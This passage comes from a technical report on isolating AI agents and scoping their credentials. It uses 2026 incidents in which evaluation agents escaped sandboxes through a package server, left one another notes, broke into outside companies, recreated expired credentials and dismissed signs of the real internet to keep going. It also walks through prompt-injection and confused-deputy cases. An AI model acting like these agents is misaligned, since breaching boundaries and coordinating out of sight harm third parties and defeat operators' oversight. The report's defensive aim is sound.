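SideKernel and the commercial product Docker Sandboxes each passed 19 of 23 tests for features such as copying files and saving settings. Three other microVM sandboxes passed 12 each. Prasakis both developed SideKernel and ran the comparison, though fixing the pass criteria in advance left less room for bias. The tests did not measure how well each sandbox resists attacks, or whether people who had avoided sandboxes would start using one.

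### Harmful actions that the policy allows

Isolation protects least when an agent's job is to change something outside its sandbox. When Microsoft's agent wrongly shut down a virtual machine, it used authority it was meant to have. A stronger sandbox would not have prevented the shutdown, because the request was supposed to leave the sandbox.

Sandlock can divide a task into stages so that no stage has both access to private records and a network connection. It does not check the information that one stage passes to the next, so a compromised stage could change an account number and pass on the wrong one through a permitted channel.

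Abdollahi and colleagues likewise say that Airlock does not guarantee protection against the misuse of authorised services. Airlock's supervisor would add the real credential to the invoice agent's request for the document-signing renewal and send it, because the payment service is an approved destination.

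## Network access: what a sandbox still lets through

Most agents need some network access. The invoice agent has to reach the mailbox, the accounting software and the payment service, and a coding agent usually has to download software packages. Network traffic that leaves a sandbox is called egress. The usual way to control it is to deny it by default and allow only connections to destinations on an allowlist. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to a network.

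LatticeFlow, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, describes an allowlist as limiting the damage from a failure "to approved destinations only". That is true only if the approved destinations can't pass the agent's requests on to anything else.

### How egress control works

The simplest check is a firewall that compares the numerical address of each connection with the list. This is imprecise, because many unrelated websites can share one address. A proxy, which is a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on the agent's behalf, can be more precise. It works roughly as follows.

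1. Code in the sandbox asks for a file from a named host. The only route out leads to the proxy.
2. The proxy looks for the host's name on the allowlist and refuses the request if the name isn't there.
3. If the proxy also has to inspect the request, it decrypts it. This works only if the administrator has set up the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate. The proxy can then allow downloads from a code-hosting site, for example, and refuse uploads.
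4. The proxy opens its own connection to the host, passes on the request and returns the answer.

METR's *Isolation Levels*, the documentation for software that runs AI evaluations, describes a strict allowlist. A sandbox starts with no internet access. Each permitted host must be listed by its exact name, and the sandbox can reach it only on the two ports that web traffic normally uses. In one option, as in Airlock, the agent's virtual machine has no network card, and a proxy outside the machine enforces the list.

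A sandbox's network rules don't cover tools that run outside it, such as the web search and code execution that some model providers offer on their own servers. METR advises operators to treat switching on such a tool as granting network access.

### A sandbox with one permitted server

Suppose a coding agent's allowlist contains only an internal package server. The server downloads software packages from public registries, keeps copies and supplies them to sandboxes. The agent can connect directly to this server but not to the registries.

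An agent's real network reach includes the services on the allowlist and everything those services can contact or change at the agent's request. Each addition may extend the reach further, so the same step is repeated until nothing new appears. For the package server, the set grows quickly.

- The server contacts public registries as part of its job, so they belong in R₁. If it will fetch a file from any address, so does most of the internet.
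- If the server accepts uploads and 200 sandboxes share it, an agent can leave files for the other 199. An allowlist with one entry has then connected 200 sandboxes that were meant to be separate.
- If the server stores passwords for other internal systems, those systems may follow.
- Once the internet is in the set, so is every outside service that lets strangers open an account, or whose users have published their keys by accident.

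It is hard to determine everything a service will do "at the agent's request", because this includes what the agent can make it do through undiscovered flaws as well as its documented functions. A cautious operator therefore assumes that the agent fully controls every permitted service, and checks what those services could contact. Under this assumption, an agent that can use a package server with an internet connection also has internet access.

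An operator can narrow the agent's access by disconnecting the package server from the internet, loading it with approved packages and making it read-only for the sandboxes. The agent can then reach little beyond the allowlist, but developers have to wait for somebody to approve each new package.

### Four operators and their boundaries

In the summer of 2026, four organisations disclosed that AI models had acted on real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each operator was mistaken about its own boundary. The last column counts from the first time agents are known to have reached the internet against the operator's intentions or, for the UK institute, from their first unsanctioned actions online.

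| Operator | What it believed | What was open | Time before it recognised the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sandboxes had no direct internet access, so they were closed | A shared package server with its own internet connection | 55 days, although one team saw signs at the start |
| Anthropic | The test machines were offline | The internet, through a configuration error | About three months for the earliest case disclosed in July, about seven for a fourth case |
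| UK AI Security Institute | Agents would use the internet to download tools | The internet, on purpose | Up to three days |
| Meta | The test machines were offline | The internet, through a configuration error | No figure |

Only OpenAI's agents broke through a boundary. Anthropic's and Meta's models used a connection that somebody had left open by mistake, and the UK institute had granted internet access without limiting its use.

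### The boundary that OpenAI's agents breached

OpenAI let its research sandboxes install software through an internal copy of Artifactory, a commercial package server. By mid-May, agents in training runs were leaving each other notes on it. They could do this without exploiting a flaw because, according to OpenAI's technical report, the company had given them a shared login. On May 26, agents exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access at about that time, but their significance was still not apparent to the leaders who handled a security incident in July.

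There were other warnings. On June 27, a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 4, heavy agent traffic knocked the package server offline, and the next day responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI withdrew the shared login, blocked the vulnerable functions and resumed testing on July 7. But the server could still reach the internet, and on July 8 agents used it to get out again.

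When an agent tried to contact the internet directly on July 9, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it, but the agent got out by going back to the package server. OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about but had left in place the connection that made them dangerous.

The agents were looking for answers to their test questions and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. They entered its production systems on July 11, and Hugging Face cut their access on July 13. The blogger Philipp Dubach added up the daily totals in Hugging Face's account and got 17,613 actions. An alert at OpenAI on July 19 started an investigation, which on July 20 linked the company's agents to the intrusion.

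OpenAI then removed the package server from that research environment and at first denied its sandboxes all outbound access. Its new design controls network access separately at the sandbox and at the surrounding cluster, and bars high-risk work from both direct and "transitive" internet access. Such work can still use a service that supplies cached web content when a task needs it. That service deserves the same suspicion as the package server, because in May other agents had used OpenAI's web cache to create material on Hugging Face with keys that users had left exposed.

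### Connections left open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the 141,006 runs reviewed had ended in unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The review began on July 23 and had found all three incidents by the next day.

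The models could reach the internet without escaping, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments, had left those environments connected. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In the most damaging incident, Claude attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations when it published its account, and neither had noticed.

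In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic found a set that its earlier search had missed. The set included a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or worse severity.

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to run cybersecurity evaluations with no internet access by default. The only permitted connection is to the model, and the keys stay outside the sandbox. For its internal tests, Anthropic has added a classifier that blocks apparent escape attempts before the tool call runs.

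Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also reached the internet from an environment run by Irregular. It altered another company's internal systems, according to Reuters' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing, The Information reports* (2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was investigating and would publish a full retrospective. Irregular called the incident the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed and said no issues remained open, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026).

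OpenAI's models had a similar incident in Irregular's tests, and Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May. All four AI developers used the same supplier, so these failures are not independent. The technology news site CTech reports that Irregular sometimes enables internet access deliberately, since real attackers have it. Whether an open connection is a serious error therefore depends on the exercise.

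### Internet access without limits on its use

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in which agents had to break into simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

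In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. The institute has found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on people being vigilant.

According to OpenAI (2026), the task prompt identified the simulated networks as the targets and named several systems as off limits, but it didn't explain what agents could and couldn't do with the open internet. Separate sandboxes also didn't isolate the agents from one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, much as OpenAI's agents had used the package server.

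UK AISI's general security monitoring triggered an alert on July 28, and staff ended every run within an hour. The test itself had no live monitoring. The institute is now adding live monitoring and detailed network controls, which it already used in its other evaluations, and it requires staff to justify internet access for a test.

### Ordinary deployments

Nearly all of these agents had been told to break into something, and their operators had switched off safeguards that customers normally get. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often an invoice agent will attack someone else's server. In preliminary experiments at OpenAI, the system prompt and harness from its coding product could reduce the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of its original level. Anthropic found that the safeguards in Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main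 incidents, and thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

The objection is weaker than it looks, though, because some of the trouble began with routine office work, where dead links and missing files are common. In OpenAI's training runs, one agent first attacked the package server over a spreadsheet task with links it couldn't open, and in the first note, an agent asked others for a missing data file. Impossible tasks also mattered in the later security tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the main test, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the package server came from those 198.

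Willison's (2026) running log of these incidents also includes cases that did not come from security tests. OpenAI agents working on web research exchanged thousands of messages by editing public wikis, and Anthropic agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department website. The wiki agents were in training, so a finished product may not behave the same way either.

The incidents are much stronger evidence about operators than about models. OpenAI and Anthropic know more about AI agents than almost any company that will deploy one, and both were wrong about what their sandboxes could reach. An agent in an accounts department could use a forgotten connection just as easily. A prompt injection could lead it to do so, although in Microsoft's case the only trigger was a screenshot the agent couldn't read.

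### Testing the boundary from inside

A configuration file records only what someone meant to allow. An operator has to test the sandbox from inside before each run to find out what it can actually reach, with checks such as these.

1. Try several outside addresses that should fail, both by name and by number. If any of them answers, the run doesn't start.
2. Contact each permitted service and make sure it does answer. Otherwise a broken network will look like a closed one.
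3. Ask each permitted service for something the agent shouldn't get, such as storing a file or fetching a page that isn't on the allowlist.
4. Leave a harmless file wherever the sandbox can write, and look for it from a second sandbox.
5. Check which of the model provider's own tools are switched on.

Anthropic asks its testing partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape. The model is told to stop and report if it succeeds, people supervise it closely, and the exercise ideally takes place inside a second sandbox. Partners should also confirm that each task can be solved, since agents tend to look for workarounds when it can't.

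Trying to reach one outside address would have exposed the open connection in Irregular's environments. Saving a file from one sandbox and looking for it from another would have revealed that OpenAI's agents could leave each other notes, though no short list of checks can be relied on to find an unknown flaw. A connection test would not have revealed a problem at the UK institute, because agents there were meant to have internet access. That case needed limits on what agents could do online.

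Telling the model that it is offline doesn't replace these controls, and can do harm if it's false. Claude often dismissed signs of the real internet as part of the simulation its prompt had described. In July, Anthropic largely accepted those explanations. By September, it had rerun parts of the incidents with altered evidence and concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its claims about a simulation also misled one of the monitors that Anthropic later tested on the transcript.

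Anthropic now recommends stating limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as facts about the environment. Some evidence suggests that this sort of wording helps, since Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with an attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that it was unauthorised. The wording is still only an instruction, so the network has to enforce the same limit.

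For the invoice agent, the mail server would probably be the problem. The agent has to reach it to read invoices, but the same server may also accept outgoing messages to any email address. Removing the server from the allowlist would stop the agent's work, so the company has to restrict what the agent's credential lets it do there.

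## Credentials issued for one task

The mail server can let the invoice agent read messages but block it from sending any, but only if the agent's credential contains enough information for the server to determine which actions to allow.

A service needs three facts about an agent's request: which agent is running (identity), whom it is working for (delegation) and what it may do (authority). When the invoice agent pays the office supplier, the identity is the invoice agent, the delegation comes from the manager who approved the invoice, and the authority is permission to pay €1,840 for that invoice. A task-scoped credential records all three for one task and then expires.

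### What an API key leaves out

An API key is a long string of characters that a service accepts from anyone who presents it. Suppose the accounts department created one for the payment service two years ago, and six programs now use it, including the invoice agent. The key identifies the account, but not which program sent a request or which employee wanted the payment, and it probably permits everything the account can do. Some services let customers restrict a key to certain operations. This limits the key's authority, but it doesn't establish which program is using the key or who delegated the task to it.

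Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, call static API keys an antipattern for agents because the keys don't identify who is using them, usually last a long time and are hard to replace. The accounts department would have to update all six programs to change its key, which gives it a reason to delay.

Giving an agent a person's own access causes similar trouble, because that access usually allows far more than any one task requires. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had let the company's coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment, and the interruption that followed lasted 13 hours. Employees said the company treated such tools as extensions of their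 users and gave them the same permissions.

Amazon disputed this account. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It added that the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one region. Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

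The two accounts differ mostly on whether to blame the agent. In both, the agent worked with an engineer's permissions, which were enough to take the service down. A credential that allowed the intended change but not deletion would probably have prevented the outage, whoever was at fault.

### Trading a broad token for a narrow one

Token exchange means trading one credential for a narrower one at a trusted issuing service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines the standard way to do this. It extends OAuth, a widely used framework that lets software act on someone's account without having their password. For the invoice agent, an exchange could work as follows.

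1. The manager signs in and approves the invoice. The harness receives a token that represents the manager, and it already has a short-lived token that identifies the invoice agent. Both stay outside the sandbox.
2. The harness sends both tokens to the issuing service. It names the payment service as the place where it will use the new token and lists what it wants to do there.
3. The issuing service authenticates the harness and checks both tokens. The manager's token can include a field that names who may act for the manager, and the issuing service compares this with the agent's token. Under the company's own policy, it also confirms that the manager approved this invoice.
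4. The issuing service signs a new token and returns it. It would not normally add a refresh token, which the harness could use to obtain more tokens later.
5. The harness attaches the new token to the payment request. The payment service compares the token's fields with the request, then pays or refuses.

With invented values, the new token might contain these fields.

| Purpose | Field | Value |
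|---|---|---|
| User | `sub` | manager@example.com |
| Agent | `act` | invoice-agent |
| Task | `task_id` | pay-0417 |
| Service | `aud` | payments.example.com |
| Invoice | `invoice` | 2026-0417 |
| Maximum amount | `max_amount` | €1,840.00 |
| Expiry | `exp` | 10:05, five minutes after issue |

The fields for the user, agent, service and expiry are standard. The company has to define the other three and program the payment service to check them.

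This token still doesn't include the supplier's bank account, so an agent misled by a fraudulent invoice could send the right amount to the wrong account. Adding the account number to the token deals with this. The token also doesn't limit the number of payments, so the agent could send €1,840 repeatedly until the token expires. To prevent that, the payment service has to record that it has paid the invoice and refuse to pay it again.

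The exchange also leaves the original tokens valid, unless the issuer has made them single-use. An agent that holds both the manager's original token and the narrow one can still do everything the original allows, so the harness has to keep the original out of the sandbox.

The harness could also omit the agent's token from the request. The standard by Jones and colleagues calls this impersonation, because the payment service can't distinguish the agent from the manager. The standard also allows delegation, in which the request includes both the manager's and the agent's tokens and so shows the payment service that the agent is acting for the manager.

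Kasselman and colleagues want the issuing service to obtain the manager's approval itself, for example through a notification on the manager's phone, and to make the final decision. Clicking "yes" in the agent's own chat window is not by itself an authorisation, because the harness could report an approval that nobody gave.

### Asking for one payment

OAuth traditionally defines permissions with short labels called scopes, such as "payments" or "read profile". A scope can't easily express permission to pay one supplier a certain amount. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, adds a structured request that can. In its main example, an app requests permission to transfer €123.50 to a named merchant at a particular bank account. The issuing service can show those details to the user, and it must refuse a request that contains a type or field it doesn't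 recognise.

A request can still grant more than its writer intended when it lists several services and permissions together, because each permission then applies to every service. Suppose the invoice agent needs to read the mailbox and write to the accounting software. If the harness requests "read" and "write" at both services in one entry, the token allows all four combinations, including writing to the mailbox, which may be enough to send mail. Separate entries for the two services avoid this.

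It can also be hard to tell whether one request is narrower than another. For example, permission to write includes permission to read in some systems but not in others. Lodderstedt and colleagues say there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests, so each service needs its own rules. An issuing service can't guarantee that it will only reduce an agent's authority unless those rules are right.

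### Binding a token to its holder

Most OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever has them. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, describes how to make a stolen token useless by itself.

The harness creates a private key and a matching public key, and the issuing service ties the token to the public key. The harness signs a fresh proof with the private key for every request. The proof covers the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. The payment service checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the one tied to the token. Someone who finds the token in a log file can't produce the proof without the private key.

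Binding also protects against a dishonest or compromised service that receives a token and tries to use it elsewhere. The audience field in the invoice token serves the same purpose, but Fett and colleagues say that restricting tokens this way has proved too cumbersome for many deployments.

However, malicious code running beside the private key can use it to sign its own requests. Fett and colleagues discuss this attack for web browsers but exclude it from their design's scope because they see no feasible defence at that level. An agent's sandbox has the same weakness if it contains the key, because an injected instruction can lead the agent to sign a request without the attacker stealing anything. The key therefore belongs outside the sandbox, with the harness or a proxy.

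The proof doesn't cover the request body either, which is where the payment amount would normally be. The connection's encryption protects the amount in transit, but a valid proof doesn't show that anyone approved that amount, so the payment service still has to check it against the limit in the token.

A large payment service may consist of many smaller services that check the supplier, update the ledger and contact the bank. If they pass the invoice agent's token among themselves, it may end up in a log or a crash report. To reduce this risk, the first service exchanges the agent's token for a transaction token, which contains the details of this transaction, including the amount, and the internal services pass that around instead. Nobody can use it for another transaction or change the amount, and the payment service's public entrance won't accept it as an access token.

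Kasselman and colleagues recommend transaction tokens for agents and the tools they call. The specification, Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman's *Transaction Tokens* (2026), is still a draft. Its working group has reached consensus on the draft and planned to submit it in December 2026 to the body that approves internet standards.

### Five minutes or ninety days

A 90-day key stays usable 25,920 times as long as a five-minute token, and that ratio is a good guide to the risk from a forgotten copy. If someone finds a week-old crash report containing both, the key probably still works, but the token has expired.

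A token's lifetime is a poor guide to the harm an attacker can do while the agent is running, since software can do a lot of damage in five minutes. Short lifetimes also achieve little if the harness can renew the token without any check, because the agent then effectively has a permanent token. The issuing service should therefore confirm at each renewal that the task is still open and that the agent still qualifies.

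A long task doesn't need a long-lived token. If the invoice agent works through forty invoices in three hours, the harness can request a token immediately before each payment, so there is no payment token to steal between payments. However, every payment then depends on the issuing service, and payments stop whenever that service is down. Expiry can also prompt an agent to look for another credential, as Microsoft found when its agent rebuilt the GitHub login.

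How quickly a company can cancel a token depends on how services check it. In a local check, the payment service verifies the issuer's signature and reads the token's fields itself. This is fast and works even when the issuer is unavailable, but it doesn't detect cancellations, so the service may keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires, which takes at most five minutes here.

Alternatively, the payment service can check with the issuing service that the token is still active, which OAuth calls introspection. A cancellation then takes effect at the next check, unless the payment service reuses an old answer. But each check adds a network request, and the payment may fail if that request does. For the invoice agent, a local check is probably enough to read an invoice, while a payment justifies the extra request.

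An ordinary API key can be easier to revoke than a signed token. If the service looks up the key in its database on every request, the company can cancel it immediately, even if it has 89 days left before it expires. But someone has to notice that the key has leaked, whereas a five-minute token expires without anyone acting.

### Credentials the sandbox never holds

A short-lived token can still leak if the agent's code can read it. Kasselman and colleagues say the model must not have access to the agent's credentials or its tools' credentials, because a prompt injection could cause it to disclose them. Microsoft goes further with Azure SRE Agent by keeping credentials out of the entire sandbox.

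Blocking unknown destinations would not have been enough, because the agent needs GitHub for its work and a thief can send a stolen GitHub credential to another project there.

The agent uses standard command-line tools that Microsoft did not rewrite. The tools request a credential in the usual way and receive an opaque handle, a reference that only the proxy outside the sandbox can turn into a credential. When the agent pushes code to GitHub, the handle works only once, for that tool call, repository and operation. A request to a different GitHub repository fails, and so does an attempt to use the handle to administer the original one.

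If a request passes these checks, the proxy adds a short-lived credential as the request leaves. The credential never appears in the sandbox's files or memory, in the text the model reads, or in the logs. The proxy also handles renewal, so with this design Microsoft's early agent would not have needed to restore its own access when the GitHub token expired.

Airlock and SideKernel also keep real credentials outside the sandbox, but Microsoft's handles are more restrictive because each one is tied to a single operation. Someone still has to choose that operation, and a handle for "make a payment" would allow the document-signing renewal. The proxy also has to parse each service's requests to recognise the operation, which is more work than checking a website's name.

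Handles protect the credentials the platform issues, but other secrets can still enter the sandbox as data. A permitted command may be designed to retrieve a database key, and a configuration file or log may contain a plaintext password. The customer's credential that Microsoft's agent saved to its memory entered this way. Microsoft is piloting an output filter meant to catch such secrets.

### The confused deputy

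A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. Suppose a clerk can view invoices but can't pay them. The clerk asks the invoice agent to pay one, and the agent sends the request with its own credential. If the payment service checks only the agent's identity, it makes the payment, and the clerk has used the agent's authority without stealing a credential or breaking into anything.

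A credential issued for one task should allow only what the user, the agent and the task all permit. If a manager can approve payments up to €10,000, the agent can make payments up to €5,000 and the task is to pay a €1,840 invoice, the limit is €1,840. For a clerk who cannot approve payments, the limit is zero. Microsoft's rule is that the environment may narrow the caller's authority but the agent must never widen it.

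The same rule should apply when agents call one another. Let A₀ be the authority the manager gives the invoice agent, and A₁ and A₂ the authority of the next two agents in the chain. Each should contain nothing that the one before it lacks:

A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀

If the invoice agent passes the job to a specialist payment agent that can normally send €50,000, the specialist can still send only €1,840 for this task. Otherwise, a restricted agent could get around its limits by passing work to a more powerful one.

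Token exchange doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. Jones and colleagues leave that to the issuing service's policy. A token can list every earlier agent in the chain, but under the standard, the receiving service should base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current agent. The token therefore has to be narrowed at each exchange, because the final service can't rely on the list of earlier agents to limit access. Kasselman and colleagues also advise tools to exchange the tokens they receive for ones that fit the next service, rather than pass them on.

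Shared memory is harder to control because no token is passed. A clerk could tell the agent that a supplier has moved to a new bank, and the agent might use that account a week later on a task for a manager. Every credential would be valid, and the manager would have approved the invoice. Microsoft deals with this by using the caller's role to decide, before the model starts work, which tools and memory are available. Ordinary users can chat with the agent but can't change behaviour that other users share. Including the approved bank account in the token would also help in the supplier case.

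Delegation also makes authority harder to withdraw correctly. Suppose the payment agent received its authority from the invoice agent. If the company withdraws the invoice agent's authority, the payment agent should lose its own too, unless the finance director also authorised it directly. The payment agent's current permissions are the same in both cases, so the system has to remember who granted them. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, calculate how much memory this takes. For one permission and N agents, a system that never withdraws authority needs about N bits, one for each agent. A system that allows withdrawal and doesn't limit who can delegate to whom can need about N² bits. For 20 agents, that is roughly 400 bits instead of 20.

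Four hundred bits take little storage, but keeping the right ones is difficult, and a model's notes are a bad place for them. Choi and colleagues gave four open-weight models pairs of cases that looked identical at first but needed opposite decisions after the same withdrawal. Given a short extract of past events, the models got both answers right in at most 2 of 16 pairs. When also given the correct decision from a trusted source, they got 15 or 16 pairs right. This is unsurprising, since they only had to follow that decision, but an agent shouldn't have to do more than that. The issuing service can keep the full record of grants and make the decision.

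### Authority that outlasts its purpose

A five-minute limit on a token is a guess at how long the task will take. If a payment finishes in ten seconds, the token stays valid for another 290 seconds after it is needed. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studies this problem in coding agents, which often keep access to a file for a whole task when they need it for one step.

His system, PORTICO, is a reference monitor between the model and its tools. It follows a contract written before the task starts. The contract lists the agent's initial permissions, any further permissions it may request, the events that end them and the actions that are always forbidden.

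In one example, a coding agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file and its test. When it finds that a second file needs the same change, it asks for access. The contract allows this, so PORTICO creates handles for reading and editing that file, which appear among the agent's options on its next turn. After the relevant tests pass, PORTICO removes the handles and rejects any attempt to reuse them, so the agent can't access the file even if it remembers the file's name.

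The event that ends a permission has to come from a trusted source, such as a test that PORTICO itself started or a person's decision. The model's own statement that it has finished doesn't end the permission. The model also can't reopen a closed permission by asking again, unless a new trusted event justifies it.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them.

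| Result | PORTICO | Permissions never withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Later attempts to reread a file allowed | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Forbidden writes carried out in scripted tests | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Forbidden actions carried out with a live model | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The live tests covered file changes, changes to version-control data and network traffic. In each test, the model used a handle legitimately and then received a malicious instruction to use it again. The clean split in results is close to what the two designs guarantee, because only one leaves the handle working. It confirms that PORTICO's mechanism works but provides little evidence of how often an agent would misuse an old permission in ordinary work. In a single run of 14 tasks on real software projects, agents took no forbidden actions under any of the six setups tested, including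 full access.

Withdrawing permissions can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In a larger set of coding tasks, many of which needed temporary access to extra files, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs. A fixed allowlist completed 180, but some of its runs went outside the contract, which never happened with PORTICO. With only the initial permissions and no way to request more, 21% of runs succeeded. In a separate set of runs on real projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42, while the version that never withdrew permissions completed all 42. Some contracts ended a permission too early or provided no way to get it back.

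Most of these results come from Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open-weight model weaker than the best current ones. In a test of newer models on three tasks with PORTICO, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 completed all three, Gemini 3.5 Flash completed one, and none broke the contract.

PORTICO can enforce only the contract it is given, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long contracts take to write or whether two people would write the same one. PORTICO also can't control a tool that bypasses it or recall an action that has already passed its checks. The invoice agent's contract could be simple. The permission to pay would end when the payment service confirmed the transfer, or at the five-minute expiry if no confirmation came.

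### Drafts and standards

The specifications for token exchange, detailed requests and proof of possession are on the standards track of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. There is no equivalent standard for agents.

The closest is the draft by Kasselman and colleagues. Its six contributors work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta. It proposes few new mechanisms and mostly explains how to combine existing ones. The draft began as an individual proposal, and its third revision appeared on July 6, 2026. An IETF working group on software identity has since adopted it, and by September 9 a working-group version called draft-ietf-wimse-aims had replaced it.

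Adoption makes the text a starting point for the group's work. It isn't a standard, and the IETF may change or abandon it. Internet drafts are valid for at most six months and carry a standard notice that they should be cited only as work in progress. A company that advertises compliance with this draft is therefore promising very little.

At a meeting in June, before the draft was adopted, one participant complained that it felt like a "shopping list of standards" and did not make clear how its two main families of standards fit together, according to minutes from the IETF (2026). Another participant answered that the group was deciding only whether the problem was worth working on. Two days earlier, at a meeting of the OAuth group, a supporter of a rival protocol called AAuth had argued that OAuth lacks the right foundation for agents. Minutes from the IETF (2026) also record a complaint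 that people were comparing solutions before agreeing on the problem.

Specifications differ on how to record who is acting for whom. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent in the field OAuth uses for client software, while the token exchange standard has a separate field for the party acting on a user's behalf. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing specifications represent these relationships inconsistently across token types, and proposes a common format. Another draft hosted by the IETF would add information about chains of agents to transaction tokens. Until companies settle on one format, a payment service that accepts agents from several suppliers may have to look for the agent's identity in several places.

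The draft also doesn't specify how to turn the agent's task into a list of services, operations and limits before requesting a token. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen during planning.

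## Deciding what a task may do

A company can limit a credential to one task only if someone knows what access the task needs. For one approved invoice, the list is short. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a harder example, in which a user tells an agent to do whatever Alice asked for in this week's email. At the start, the only known requirement is that the agent has to find the email. Alice's email asks for a summary of recent inbox messages to be posted on Slack, so the agent also needs to read the inbox and send Slack messages. One of the inbox messages contains an injected instruction to forward everything to an outsider. Alice's request, which creates a legitimate need for more access, and the injected instruction both reach the agent as text it reads while working.

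There are four main ways to decide what access a task gets.

| Approach | Who decides, and when | How it gives too much | How it gives too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles | An administrator, when the company deploys the agent | Each task gets everything that any task in the role might need | An unusual task needs something outside the role |
| Rules for each tool | A developer or administrator, before any task starts | A permitted tool accepts the wrong recipient or amount | A blanket ban blocks legitimate uses |
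| Rules generated from the request | A model, when the task arrives | The model writes a loose rule | The task needs a step that the request didn't mention |
| Widening on request | A person or program, when the agent asks | The approver agrees to something harmful | The approver refuses or doesn't answer |

### Fixed roles and rules for each tool

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) compared setting an agent's permissions by role with setting them for each task. The study used 600 invented tasks for six departments of a fictional company, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it needed. It measured exposure relative to an agent that held all 15, giving riskier permissions more weight. On 100 test tasks, limiting the agent to its department's role reduced exposure by 27.9%. Adding a small model that predicted the necessary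 permissions from the task description increased the reduction to 84.4%.

However, 23% of the tasks then lacked at least one permission they needed. Noyan's target, chosen in advance, was below 10%, and no setting met it. The exposure figure also counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so it makes a system that refuses too much look better than it is.

Fixed bans can be just as clumsy. One of Noyan's rules prevents an agent from both reading uploaded files and making web requests, since the combination could leak a document. The rule would have blocked 31% of the data department's tasks if it had been applied to whole roles. None of those tasks needed to read an uploaded file, but the role allowed it, so they would have lost web access.

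Rules for each tool have a different weakness, which *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with a banking task. A user asks an agent to adjust a rent payment to match the landlord's notice, which means changing one scheduled payment to 1,200. The agent also reads an injected instruction to redirect another scheduled payment to an attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule that allows the tool for the rent change also allows the theft.

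Rules can also restrict a tool's inputs, such as the payment number and amount, but some conditions can't be written as input restrictions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares security instructions written for Claude Code with the product's built-in permission controls. The instruction "Never commit secrets", for example, depends on what a file contains, and no permission pattern inspects that.

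### Rules generated from the request

In *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), a language model writes new rules for each task and ordinary software enforces them. If Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails, the rules might forbid deletion and allow the agent to send messages only from her account, only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line.

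The model that writes the rules receives the request and some information the developer trusts, such as email addresses and file names. It doesn't receive the contents of emails, so an injected message can't influence the rules. This also means it can't write good rules for a request like "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email".

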